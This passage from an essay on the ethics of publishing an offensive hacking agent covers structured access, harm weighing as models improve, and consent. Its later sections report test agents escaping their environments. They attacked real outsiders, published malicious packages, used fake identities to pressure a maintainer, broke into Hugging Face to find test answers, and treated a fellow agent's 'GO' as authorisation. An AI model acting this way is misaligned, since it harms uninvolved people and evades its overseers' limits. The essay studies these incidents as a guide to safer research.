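Giving code to people who ask for it lets other scientists check the results. CTFAgent's developers chose this kind of release for their agent, which does capture-the-flag exercises (practice hacking puzzles in which the player retrieves a hidden piece of text), and they review each request before giving access. Such a review is hard to do well because researchers are not trained to check identities, and a criminal can have a university email address. Somebody also has to answer requests after the researchers have changed jobs. Once the code is on another person's computer, the developers cannot get it back or see what that person does with it.

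Withholding everything avoids these problems, but it makes the results hard to verify and stops defenders from studying the agent. If attackers already have something equally capable, the secrecy affects only honest readers.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, publishing four sizes of the model between February and November 2019 and looking for signs of misuse along the way. In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group of companies and research organisations, recommended that researchers and conferences consider harmful uses before publication. Gradual release is less useful for an agent, because a scaffold that is weak today can become dangerous when another company releases a better model.

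### Giving defenders access first

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but it did not offer the model to the general public. It gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing. This is structured access, in which people use a capability through a controlled service that can check, log and refuse their requests, without receiving the model itself.

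Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, plus $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. After that, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of text) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced. The company also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

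Anthropic described some flaws that maintainers had already fixed. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. For many unfixed flaws, the company published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the full description. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but Anthropic can later publish the description and prove that it was already written in April.

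The early results were impressive for finding flaws but much less so for fixing them. In a May update on *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. In Anthropic's own scan of open-source software, reviewers checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated serious. They found that about 91% were real and 62% were serious. But only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to maintainers had a patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

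The 90-day deadlines had not yet passed in May, so a low number was unsurprising. But by November, maintainers had patched only about 12% of all the flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk", and began offering open-source projects free regular scans.

The British government's AI Security Institute provided evidence from outside the company in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22. The next best model, Claude Opus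 4.6, averaged 16.

A month later the Institute tested a newer version of the model. According to results quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026), it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on the same network and 3 of 10 on a second one that no model had solved before. Neither network had anyone defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The tests therefore show that it could take over a small, poorly defended network once inside, but not how it would do against a well-defended one.

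Restricting a model achieves little if attackers can get an equally good one elsewhere, and critics of Project Glasswing say they can. Security expert Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, wrote that it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and complained that Anthropic would not release the details needed to check. Others claim that smaller open-weight models can reproduce much of Mythos's work.

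This argument has some merit. Anthropic accepts that many publicly available models can find large numbers of flaws. But Schneier's flat denial is hard to reconcile with Mozilla's experience, and the Institute's tests found a clear lead in carrying out a long attack. The smaller models' results depend on how people test them, because recognising a flaw in a short piece of code that someone has already picked out is much easier than finding it in a whole operating system. The restriction probably denied attackers something in April, mainly the ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, but Anthropic expected other companies to catch up soon.

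Access has since widened considerably. In June Anthropic admitted 150 more organisations, including power, water and healthcare companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). That month it also released a new model to the public as Claude Fable 5 and to approved defenders, with some safeguards lifted, as Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI was already vetting security researchers in a similar way, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported.

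Since October, defenders have applied through three levels of access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes. Existing Glasswing members move to the highest.

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
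| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, building attack tools and exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Anthropic generally keeps records of what these users do, and can withdraw access at any time. It forbids some uses at every level, including extortion and mass destruction of data. A researcher who emails out code has none of these controls. But the controls depend on Anthropic choosing the right people and on approved users protecting their accounts. The conditions for access also exclude defenders who cannot meet them, which is a question of justice as well as security.

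The newest restricted model, Mythos 5.2, came out in November. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that it was better at finding flaws and less likely to break out of its test environment. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the release of new advanced models to the general public so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Approved defenders could still use Mythos 5.2 in early December.

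### What the university team could do

The university team could easily tell the company behind its model, and doing so might do some good. The team could send the prompts and records from the agent's three successful break-ins so that the company could look for similar activity.

No clearinghouse is an obvious recipient for the report. CERT/CC comes closest, but it might well decline because the team has found no new vulnerability. FLARE-AI would let the team contact CERT/CC and the model's developer with a single form. The team should describe the agent as a hazard and give its planned publication date, since recipients need that date to decide what is urgent.

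If the team followed the Forum's tiers, it would publish the success rate, the kinds of flaws involved, the models it used and the limits of the experiment. It would share the prompts and code only with trusted researchers. To make up for withholding them from other readers, the team could ask another laboratory to run the agent and confirm the paper's results, much as STREAM recommends for sensitive details.

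In a partial release, the team should treat the prompts and the code alike. If it shares both on request, it needs written conditions and a named person who will still be handling requests in a few years.

Giving defenders first access would help less here, because the team cannot restrict other companies' models. It could run the agent on its own computers for organisations that want a test and can prove they own the machines to be tested, but they would learn little, since an ordinary scanner can already look for known flaws. The team might instead ask Anthropic for access to a stronger model. But building attack tools requires Red Team Access, and the application guidance covers in-house testers, testing firms and government teams but has no category for academic research groups.

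But a stronger model could change the decision about the code. If the team's agent improved as much as cochise did with one new generation of models, it would break into 48 to 75 of the 100 test machines instead of 3. The team should therefore publish the paper but hold back the prompts and code for now, because it can't take them back once they are released.

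## Beneficence: weighing harm that grows after publication

The university team had a good reason to withhold its code, since a stronger model could make the agent far more dangerous without any further work by the team. This is a question of beneficence under the Menlo principles, and researchers meet that duty mainly by weighing a study's benefits against its harms. That is hard for an attack agent, because the harm can keep growing after they have weighed it.

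### How the weighing works

The procedure in *The Menlo Report* starts with a list of benefits and harms for everyone in the stakeholder analysis, including society as a whole. Researchers should base the list on accepted facts or studies and include harms other than damage to machines, such as loss of money, privacy, reputation or legal rights. One way to find harms is to look up the laws that apply and ask whose interests they protect. The working group warned against relying on this method alone, since law and technology develop at different speeds.

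For the university team's agent, the list might begin like this:

| Who | Possible benefit | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Other researchers | Can check the results and build on the code | Little |
| Organisations that test their own networks | A cheap rehearsal of a real attack | Damage if the agent breaks something during the test |
| Owners and users of unpatched machines | Better protection, if defenders act on the results | Break-ins, theft, loss of access |
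| Software maintainers | Learn which known flaws agents exploit | More urgent requests for help if attacks increase |

The list should also include criminals, but not the team's career prospects, because researchers have to justify risks to individuals by the benefits to society.

The team then has to decide whether the benefits justify the harms. The working group's standard is a reasonable researcher, someone with the knowledge, skill, attention and judgment that the research community requires of its members. Such a person neither ignores risk nor insists on avoiding all of it. The working group also wanted ethics boards to compare a study's risks with those people already tolerate. If live malicious software might escape from a researcher's laboratory, the board should remember that such software infects computers every day.

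Researchers also plan for harm that happens despite their precautions. They write down whom to warn and prepare for unlikely but severe disasters. An ethics board reviews riskier studies at least once a year and can stop them. Dittrich, Kenneally and Bailey's Companion to the Menlo Report describes the aim as reducing risks over the lifecycle of the research, but a published agent can outlast the research by years. Once strangers have downloaded the agent, the board cannot stop its use, and the team does not know whom to warn.

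### What the team cannot know in advance

Happe and colleagues argue that an agent's behaviour, impact and users are indeterminate, meaning that its makers cannot fix or predict them.

The agent's behaviour is uncertain because the model may issue different commands each time, even with the same scaffold and target. Asking the model to explain its choices doesn't help much, since it can make up reasons afterwards. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, ran an early version of cochise six times against the same test network, stopping each run after two hours. The agent took different routes but captured one to three user accounts in every run. A team can therefore estimate roughly how often its agent succeeds without knowing which commands it will use. Switching to a new model is a bigger problem because it can change the success rate.

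The impact is uncertain because the agent has a general goal and a wide choice of tools. A website it scans can also contain hidden instructions that redirect it to another target. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test.

Penetration testers used to spend years learning the trade, and they picked up its ethics along the way. A user who rents a model and types in a goal can skip both the training and the ethics.

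Happe and colleagues accept that each kind of uncertainty has precedents, including Metasploit. A fuzzer, which feeds software random input to make it crash, has unpredictable results, but it produces only a list of crashes. A network scanner can disable delicate equipment in a power plant, but few people can reach that equipment. In each case, other limits kept the danger manageable. As far as Happe and colleagues know, agents are the first attack tools to weaken all those limits at once.

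The closest counterexample is probably the self-spreading worm. The Morris worm of 1988 reached thousands of computers that its author had not individually picked, and releasing a copy of a worm takes no skill. But a worm only repeats the attacks its author wrote, whereas an agent can come up with others, so the worm does not refute the claim that the combination is new. The claim that the three kinds of uncertainty are independent is weaker. Happe and colleagues attribute the open-ended impact partly to the agent's unpredictable actions, so controlling its behaviour would also limit its impact.

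### A result that changes by itself

Suppose, in invented units, that publishing the agent brings 10 units of benefit, and that the harm would be 100 units if someone were certain to misuse it and every attack worked. If the chance of misuse is 0.2, the expected harm is 100 × success rate × 0.2. At the 3% success rate the team measured, that is 0.6 units. The benefit is more than 16 times as large, so a reasonable researcher would publish.

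Then somebody swaps in a newer model. If the agent improved as much as cochise did, its success rate would rise 16- to 25-fold:

| Situation | Success rate | Benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| At publication | 3% | 10 | 0.6 |
| After a 16-fold increase | 48% | 10 | 9.6 |
| After a 25-fold increase | 75% | 10 | 15 |

The harm overtakes the benefit at a success rate of 50%, which is inside the range, although nobody has changed a line of the published code. (Even a favourable total might not justify harming people who never agreed to the risk, but that is a matter of respect for persons.)

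The formula also helps to test the argument about combined uncertainty, because behaviour affects the success rate, impact affects the 100 units, and users affect the chance of misuse. Doubling one of these doubles the harm, and doubling all three raises it eightfold, from 0.6 to 4.8. At a 48% success rate, the chance of misuse would have to fall from 0.2 to 0.0125 to bring the harm back down to 0.6. A controlled service that checks its users might achieve that, but published code cannot. Happe and colleagues' argument is therefore much stronger against open release than against building agents at all.

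The 16- to 25-fold increase comes from *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026), which measures accounts captured per hour rather than the chance of success, so 48% and 75% should not be read as forecasts. The agent averaged 15.77 accounts an hour with Gemini 3 Flash and 37.75 with Claude Opus 4.7, compared with 1.8 per two-hour run in 2025. That is an increase of about 17-fold or 42-fold, depending on the model, and part of it may come from changes to the scaffold. If success means capturing at least one account, the agent already succeeded in every run in 2025, so its success rate could not rise.

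The starting figure is also uncertain. With 3 break-ins in 100 attempts, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%. If the true rate were 8.5%, a sixfold improvement would be enough for the harm to equal the benefit.

A more important assumption is that the benefit stays at 10. Companies testing their own networks can also switch to the newer model. Suppose 0.4 of the 10 units comes from such testing and grows in proportion to the success rate. After a 16-fold increase, the total benefit is 9.6 + 6.4 = 16 units and the harm is 9.6. After a 25-fold increase, the benefit is 19.6 and the harm is 15. A small amount of defensive use would therefore keep publication worthwhile if it grew as fast as misuse.

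### Do better models help attackers or defenders?

There is a theoretical reason to doubt that it will. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) use game theory to study how an AI company should release a model that both attackers and defenders want. In their game, the attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit. The defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. A better model speeds up the technical work on both sides but does not shorten the wait. Landolt and colleagues found that defenders gain from getting a new model before attackers do, while giving it to both sides at once does not help defenders and can hurt them.

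The result depends on their assumptions, including that the attacker cares only about doing damage, and a panel of language models estimated how capable each side would be. But the situation they warn about resembles what happens when a scaffold is published, since everyone gets it on the same day and can upgrade it with the same models.

Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, looked for experimental evidence. Their October study used five software environments whose flaws had no published solutions, because a model may have seen the answers to a public test during training. Four contained flaws the researchers had investigated, including some they had reported privately that were still unpatched. They built the fifth as a variant of a protocol.

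The main comparison covered seven combinations of model and scaffold. Each had three hours per task to submit either a working exploit or a repair, depending on its role. Fixed grading programs scored every attempt from 0 to 1, and a repair also had to keep the software working.

| Environment | Average attack score | Average repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.324 | 0.379 |
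| C | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 |

Repair did better in two environments and attack in three. Averaged over all five, attack led by 0.164, but the two are not scored on a common scale, so half credit for a repair is not necessarily equivalent to half credit for an attack. The researchers also picked software they knew well instead of a random sample. In a separate test of OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Sol, repair led by 0.067 over 15 matched pairs, but attack led by 0.167 when environment A was left out.

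Heldt and colleagues also gave three systems 209 publicly known memory flaws to attack and to repair. Two of the systems used the same scaffold, OpenCode, with different OpenAI models, which is very close to the situation that worried the university team. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the scaffold produced 161 successful attacks and 175 successful repairs. With the later GPT-5.5, it produced 201 attacks and 178 repairs, an increase of 40 attacks but only 3 repairs. This is a direct example of a model swap that helped attack much more than repair, although it covers only one pair of models and one broad type of flaw, and repair did better than attack in two sets of cryptographic tasks.

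Some repairs also failed later. After a defender stopped the original exploit, at least one other exploit worked in 92 of 524 test intervals (about 18%), though some of those intervals covered unfinished repairs. In a series of repeated contests, the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. This result is less decisive than it sounds because the attacker could read each patch, the same sessions continued from round to round, and a repair that broke the program counted as a win for the attacker.

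This is a reason not to assume that defensive benefits will keep pace with the harm, though it doesn't settle whether AI helps attackers or defenders more in general. The study tests only whether a patch works, and real owners still have to install it. The university team's agent exploits flaws that were already known, so writing patches is not the obstacle, and a smarter model does little for owners who never update. For this agent, it is probably better to assume that the benefit stays roughly fixed.

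### Would the newer model need the code?

Publication is responsible only for the harm it adds. So far the example has counted every successful attack with the agent, but a newer model might succeed at some of those attacks without the scaffold. If it succeeds 48% of the time with the scaffold and 40% without it, publication adds 100 × 0.08 × 0.2 = 1.6 units of harm instead of 9.6. If the rates are equal, publication adds none.

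Happe and Cito use this argument to defend releasing cochise, which is only 630 lines of code. They write that its offensive capability "stems from the underlying LLMs rather than from our prototype", and they expect scaffolds to shrink as models improve.

Language models have come to need less specialized tooling to attack networks. In 2025 Anthropic's Frontier Red Team reported that models fully took over 5 of 10 test networks with a special toolkit called Incalmo, and none without it. By January 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could take over a minority of the networks with standard tools, according to an Anthropic post quoted in Schneier on Security's *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (2026). *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a comparison of automated attack systems, likewise found that a simple loop can match or beat more elaborate designs on easy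 and medium tasks.

Scaffolds seem to matter more for weaker models. Happe and Cito cite earlier work in which a structured scaffold improved smaller models' attacks on networks of several machines. In their own pilot runs, a minimal scaffold designed for programming tasks got a first foothold in the test network but went no further. They caution that they tested only one such scaffold with one model, but the result suggests that their 630 lines help. Small open-weight models are also the ones an attacker can run privately, so publication may add the most harm where no provider is monitoring use.

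The counterfactual argument also lowers the estimated benefit. If the scaffold adds nothing, defenders have little use for it either. Researchers can still use it to check and compare results, which is the main reason Happe and Cito give for releasing theirs. If the benefit fell from 10 to 2 units and the added harm to zero, publishing would still be right, but it would do little good.

The team can measure how much its scaffold adds by running several models with and without it. It should change one thing at a time. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) compares an older, human-guided version of an attack tool called PentestGPT, running the open model Kimi K2.5, with a newer autonomous version running Claude. The newer combination completed attacks that the older one could not, but because both the tool version and the model changed, the comparison can't show which made the difference. The team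 should also repeat its runs, since one success may be luck. The experiment in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) ran each model 100 times with the same target, prompt and scaffold.

Judging each publication separately can understate the harm they do together. If ten teams publish similar scaffolds, each can truthfully say that attackers would have had the other nine anyway, even though the ten teams together gave attackers the tool.

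### Who is responsible for a model upgrade?

The philosopher Luciano Floridi's theory of distributed moral responsibility covers harms that many people produce together through actions that are neither good nor evil in themselves. As Happe and colleagues explain it, everyone who helped cause the harm is fully responsible by default, whatever they intended, although other considerations can override this. If a criminal attacked a hospital with the university team's agent, the team and the company behind the model could also be responsible under this theory, along with the criminal.

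Happe and colleagues object with a thought experiment. A researcher builds an agent with the best safeguards available. Years later, someone installs a new model that can get around them. Nobody could reasonably have anticipated the new ability or how it defeats the safeguards. Blaming the researcher would be "backdating accountability" to a time when they could neither foresee nor prevent the harm. The researcher still helped cause the harm and may have other duties, but the case for blame is weaker.

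Not having been able to foresee a harm is a fair defence, but researchers can no longer use it for the general growth in capability. In 2023, a researcher who had mostly seen GPT-3.5 struggle with hacking tools could plausibly have failed to foresee how much models would improve. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute wrote that two years earlier the best models "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks", whereas Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks. Anyone publishing an agent now should expect some later model to make it more effective, even if they cannot say which model or by how much. The reasonable-researcher standard allows for this change, because the working group expected ideas of what is reasonable to develop as researchers learned more. Researchers may still have a good excuse if someone finds a surprising way around a particular safeguard.

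Publication can still be justified when the team expects harm to grow. If the team thinks success is equally likely to stay at 3% or rise to 75%, the expected harm is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 15 = 7.8 units, which is below the benefit of 10. The chance of the higher rate would have to exceed about 65% for the expected harm to outweigh the benefit. But the team has to make this estimate, and few do. Happe and Cito audited published papers and found that only 4% said better models would also increase the potential for abuse. They propose that every ethics statement explain how future models could change its analysis.

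Distributed responsibility is also hard to apply in practice, as *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* points out. Somebody has to decide how much responsibility falls on each person, often without knowing what each one did. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* suggests making this easier by separating the kinds of accountability. For example, a weapon's manufacturer might owe the victims compensation, while the commander who used it loses promotion. For an offensive agent, the attacker could face criminal charges, while the researchers could owe the public an explanation and help in limiting the damage.

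*Find the Gap* shifts the emphasis from blaming people for the past to making them act more responsibly in future. This suits the makers of an agent because, after publication, they can still test it with each major new model and warn defenders if it has become much better. Testing need not cost much. At the hourly rates Happe and Cito report for cochise, five two-hour runs would cost about $18 with Gemini 3 Flash or $214 with Claude Opus 4.7.

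The university team should therefore run its first such test before releasing anything, using the strongest model it can get and a few small open-weight ones, each with and without the scaffold. If the scaffold makes little difference to any of them, releasing the code would do little harm. If it makes a small model that anyone can run privately into a competent attacker, the team should withhold the code and prompts.

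## Respect for persons: people who never agreed to be targets

Even if releasing the university team's agent did more good than harm overall, the people whose machines it helped criminals break into would never have agreed to the risk. The Menlo principle of respect for persons requires researchers to treat people as able to decide for themselves what happens to them, which researchers do mainly by asking for informed consent. Asking for consent works for an experiment with known participants, but much less well for a tool that strangers will use later.

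### How consent works

Informed consent is a process in which a researcher accurately describes a project and its risks, and each subject accepts or declines. *The Menlo Report* divides it into notice, comprehension and voluntariness. Notice is usually a written document describing the benefits and risks. For comprehension, the language should be simple enough for an American eighth-grader, aged about 13, to read. Voluntariness means that people can refuse, or withdraw later, without suffering for it. Consent would not be voluntary if an internet company threatened to give worse service to customers who declined to join a study.

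Consent to one study also does not cover other uses of its results, and one member of an organisation cannot consent for the rest.

Researchers who study networks often cannot ask everyone. The working group's examples are the millions of people whose traffic crosses a major internet link, and the owners of hundreds of thousands of hijacked computers in a botnet. In such cases an ethics board can waive consent if four conditions hold:

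1. The research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects.
2. The waiver will not adversely affect their rights and welfare.
3. Researchers could not practicably do the research without it.
4. Whenever appropriate, the subjects receive further relevant information afterwards.

Researchers usually request a waiver because of the third condition, but being unable to ask people for consent is not enough if the study could seriously hurt them.

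The working group accepted that a service provider could consent on behalf of its customers to research with minimal risk, and wanted researchers to check what the customers had agreed to in their contracts. Such consent would rarely cover tests of an attack agent. A hosting company can invite a team to attack its own servers, but a test that might delete customers' records is well above minimal risk.

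Beyond consent, the working group also asked researchers to respect people a study affects but does not target, and wrote that these people may have a right to autonomy too. This part of the principle matters most for an offensive agent, but it is also the vaguest, because the guidelines do not explain how researchers can respect the autonomy of people they cannot identify.

### Agreeing to an experiment and agreeing to its consequences

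People who discuss consent in this kind of research often merge two questions: whether the people involved in an experiment agreed to it, and whether anyone could agree to what strangers later do with the artefact.

Whether an experiment needs permission is a separate question from whether its agent could do harm after release. The university team attacked only machines in its own laboratory, so it needed nobody else's permission for the experiment, but the agent could still hurt outsiders once released. If a team secretly tested an agent on a hospital's network and then destroyed the agent, nobody could misuse it later, but the team would still have experimented on the hospital without permission.

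Consent to later misuse seems impossible. The team cannot give proper notice because it does not know who will use the agent, against which machine, or with which model. Nobody can properly understand a risk that may grow 16-fold when a new model comes out. The owner of a machine also cannot withdraw once strangers have copied the code.

Asking everyone for consent would not help much either. Suppose 10,000 people own vulnerable machines and each has a 99.9% chance of agreeing to the release, independently of the others. The chance that all of them agree is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. If publication required everyone's consent, a few objectors could stop almost any security research, including research that protects them.

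There is a good argument that later misuse is only a matter of harm, which researchers should weigh under beneficence. Researchers running a covert experiment cannot get a result without the people they experiment on, and those people can object to being used even if nothing bad happens to them. The university team, by contrast, does not need anyone to be a victim of its agent. Its paper would be just as good if no criminal ever downloaded the code, and outsiders would then have little to complain about.

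But consent still matters when somebody uses the agent, because the target owner's permission separates a penetration test from a crime. A controlled service that makes users prove they own their targets therefore protects people's right to decide whether their systems are tested, as well as reducing the number of attacks.

Lack of consent also affects which trade-offs are acceptable. If the owners had accepted the risk in return for better security, the team could fairly weigh their losses against their gains. They did not, so the team needs another way to justify the risk to them. Contractualism, a modern relative of Kant's ethics, offers one. Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023) describe it in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* as the view that people should act in ways that nobody could reasonably reject.

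Patients of a clinic with an old, unpatched server could reasonably reject an open release of the code if checking users first would provide nearly the same benefits, because they would bear a risk mostly for other people's convenience. They would have a weaker objection to the paper, which might persuade the clinic to update its server. Later misuse is therefore mainly a question of harm, but because the victims did not agree to the risk, the team should need a better reason for exposing them than a small overall gain.

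### Two studies that did not ask

In a study of the Linux kernel that they later withdrew, researchers at the University of Minnesota did not get consent from the project's reviewers. The researchers sent them "hypocrite commits", proposed changes that looked like small repairs but would have introduced security flaws. The researchers said they had warned the reviewers before any of the flawed changes could enter the kernel.

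The reviewers were the people being tested, although the ethics board had ruled that the study had no human subjects. According to Sri Ramulu and colleagues, the researchers had not realised that they were enrolling participants without consent. Kohno and colleagues add that the researchers misjudged how people would see an experiment on a live project.

Because of the board's ruling, nobody had to apply the four conditions for a waiver. Even if warning the reviewers would have spoiled the test, the researchers could have asked the project's leaders for permission, just as penetration testers get permission from a company's management without telling the staff. If the researchers' account is right, the study did little or no damage to Linux users. Developers were still angry that the researchers had taken up their time and abused their trust, and banned contributions from the university.

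Researchers at the University of Zurich went further in a covert study of AI persuasion, which became public in April 2025. Posing as ordinary users, they posted comments written by language models over several months on Reddit's r/changemyview, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Some comments described invented personal experiences, including that of a rape survivor. For some replies, the researchers first used a model to guess personal details about the recipient, such as age, gender and politics, from that person's earlier posts.

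According to the researchers' draft results, the AI comments changed minds at three to six times the human rate. The researchers told the forum's moderators about the study only afterwards. A university ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the researchers decided not to publish. Sri Ramulu and colleagues list the study among recent work with ethically ambiguous methods.

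The Zurich study would have had difficulty meeting the conditions for a waiver. Lying to strangers about sexual violence to change their opinions is hard to call minimal risk, and the forum's users had agreed to argue with people, not with software that had profiled them. Experimenting on them was probably unnecessary too. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on posts downloaded from the same forum, without interacting with its users.

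### Test agents that reached outsiders

In the Linux and Reddit studies, researchers at least chose the people they experimented on. In 2026, several organisations testing AI agents found that the agents had attacked outsiders nobody had chosen.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents, all during capture-the-flag exercises that an outside partner built for the company. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the models could reach real systems.

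| Model | What it did | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, then used stolen login details to enter a database | The owners of 15 systems that installed the package; a security company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | A company that shared its name with the fictional target, and its users |
| An internal research model | Broke into accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real | Unrelated third parties |
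| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Third parties |

Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected, but some of them waited more than six months. The incident with the early version of Opus 4.6 took place in January, and the company discovered it only in August, after an earlier search of about 141,000 records had missed it.

None of the instructions listed which systems the models were allowed to attack. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed it was a permitted target. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Telling an agent whose permission it has can therefore reduce unauthorised attacks.

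Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully change its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but by September it had concluded that the models reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of 43 runs.

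In the most serious case, the agent offered malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. This is close to what the Minnesota researchers did to the Linux developers, except that nobody at AISI had planned it. The agent also sent files to real people, and one recipient, who was suspicious, opened the code safely in an isolated environment. AISI told GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to notify the users involved.

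The maintainer had to deal with a campaign of deception as part of an experiment he or she knew nothing about. Someone judging only by outcomes might call the incident a near miss, because AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The lack of harm was partly luck, since AISI says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

AISI has since tested whether the agent would respect outsiders if it understood that they were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated versions of the incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. These were simulations, and the model may have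 treated them as such. Still, AISI (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Researchers therefore cannot rely on the agent to notice who has not consented.

In the most extensive of these intrusions, OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several service credentials. The company found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets it hosts. It rebuilt the affected systems, called in outside specialists, reported the intrusion to the police and advised its users to replace their access tokens.

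When Hugging Face published this on 16 July, it did not know who was behind the attack. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and disclosed its role the next day. Hugging Face therefore spent several days investigating OpenAI's experiment as a crime. OpenAI (2026) also found that its agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. The holders of those accounts had even less to do with the experiment than Hugging Face, which hosted material about the test.

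The agents' records contain some odd reasoning about permission. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent noted that attacking Hugging Face might be outside the intended scope of its task. Another hesitated to run code on the company's systems until a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. Other agents refused to take part. Nobody had asked Hugging Face, the only party that could have authorised the attack.

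All three organisations involved outsiders by accident, which makes the incidents less blameworthy than a deliberate covert study. But the Menlo duty to respect people whom research affects but does not target applies to accidents that researchers could have anticipated. Before the summer of 2026, a small team might have thought this kind of accident far-fetched. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.

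The university team should therefore make sure that its own experiment stays in the laboratory. Before each test, it should list the machines the agent may attack and make all others unreachable. Afterwards, it should search the agent's records for contact with anything not on the list, and notify the owners if it finds any. Anthropic's experience suggests that the team may need to search more than once.

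### When rights and outcomes point different ways

Kohno and colleagues invented a set of dilemmas to show why security researchers disagree about ethics even when they agree on the facts. They compare two approaches. Consequentialist ethics evaluates an action by its results, usually by adding up the benefits and harms to everyone. Under deontological ethics, which starts from duties and rights, some ways of treating people are wrong even when the overall result is good. The Menlo principles contain both approaches, since beneficence is mostly about results and respect for persons mostly about rights.

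In their main example, researchers find a flaw in a wireless medical implant. The manufacturer has gone out of business, so nobody can repair the device. In this hypothetical case, no one will ever exploit the flaw, and publishing it would teach the field nothing. The implant adds ten years to a patient's life. The researchers must tell either everyone or no one, because a warning to doctors alone would leak.

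If the researchers disclose the flaw, some patients will fear an attack that will never come. Others will have the implant removed, or refuse to get one, and die earlier. A consequentialist would therefore keep quiet. A deontologist would disclose the flaw, even if most patients would prefer not to know, because patients have a right to make an informed choice about what is in their bodies. Kohno and colleagues do not say which answer is right. They also stress that the example is artificial, since real researchers could involve a regulator and work with doctors on how to word the warning.

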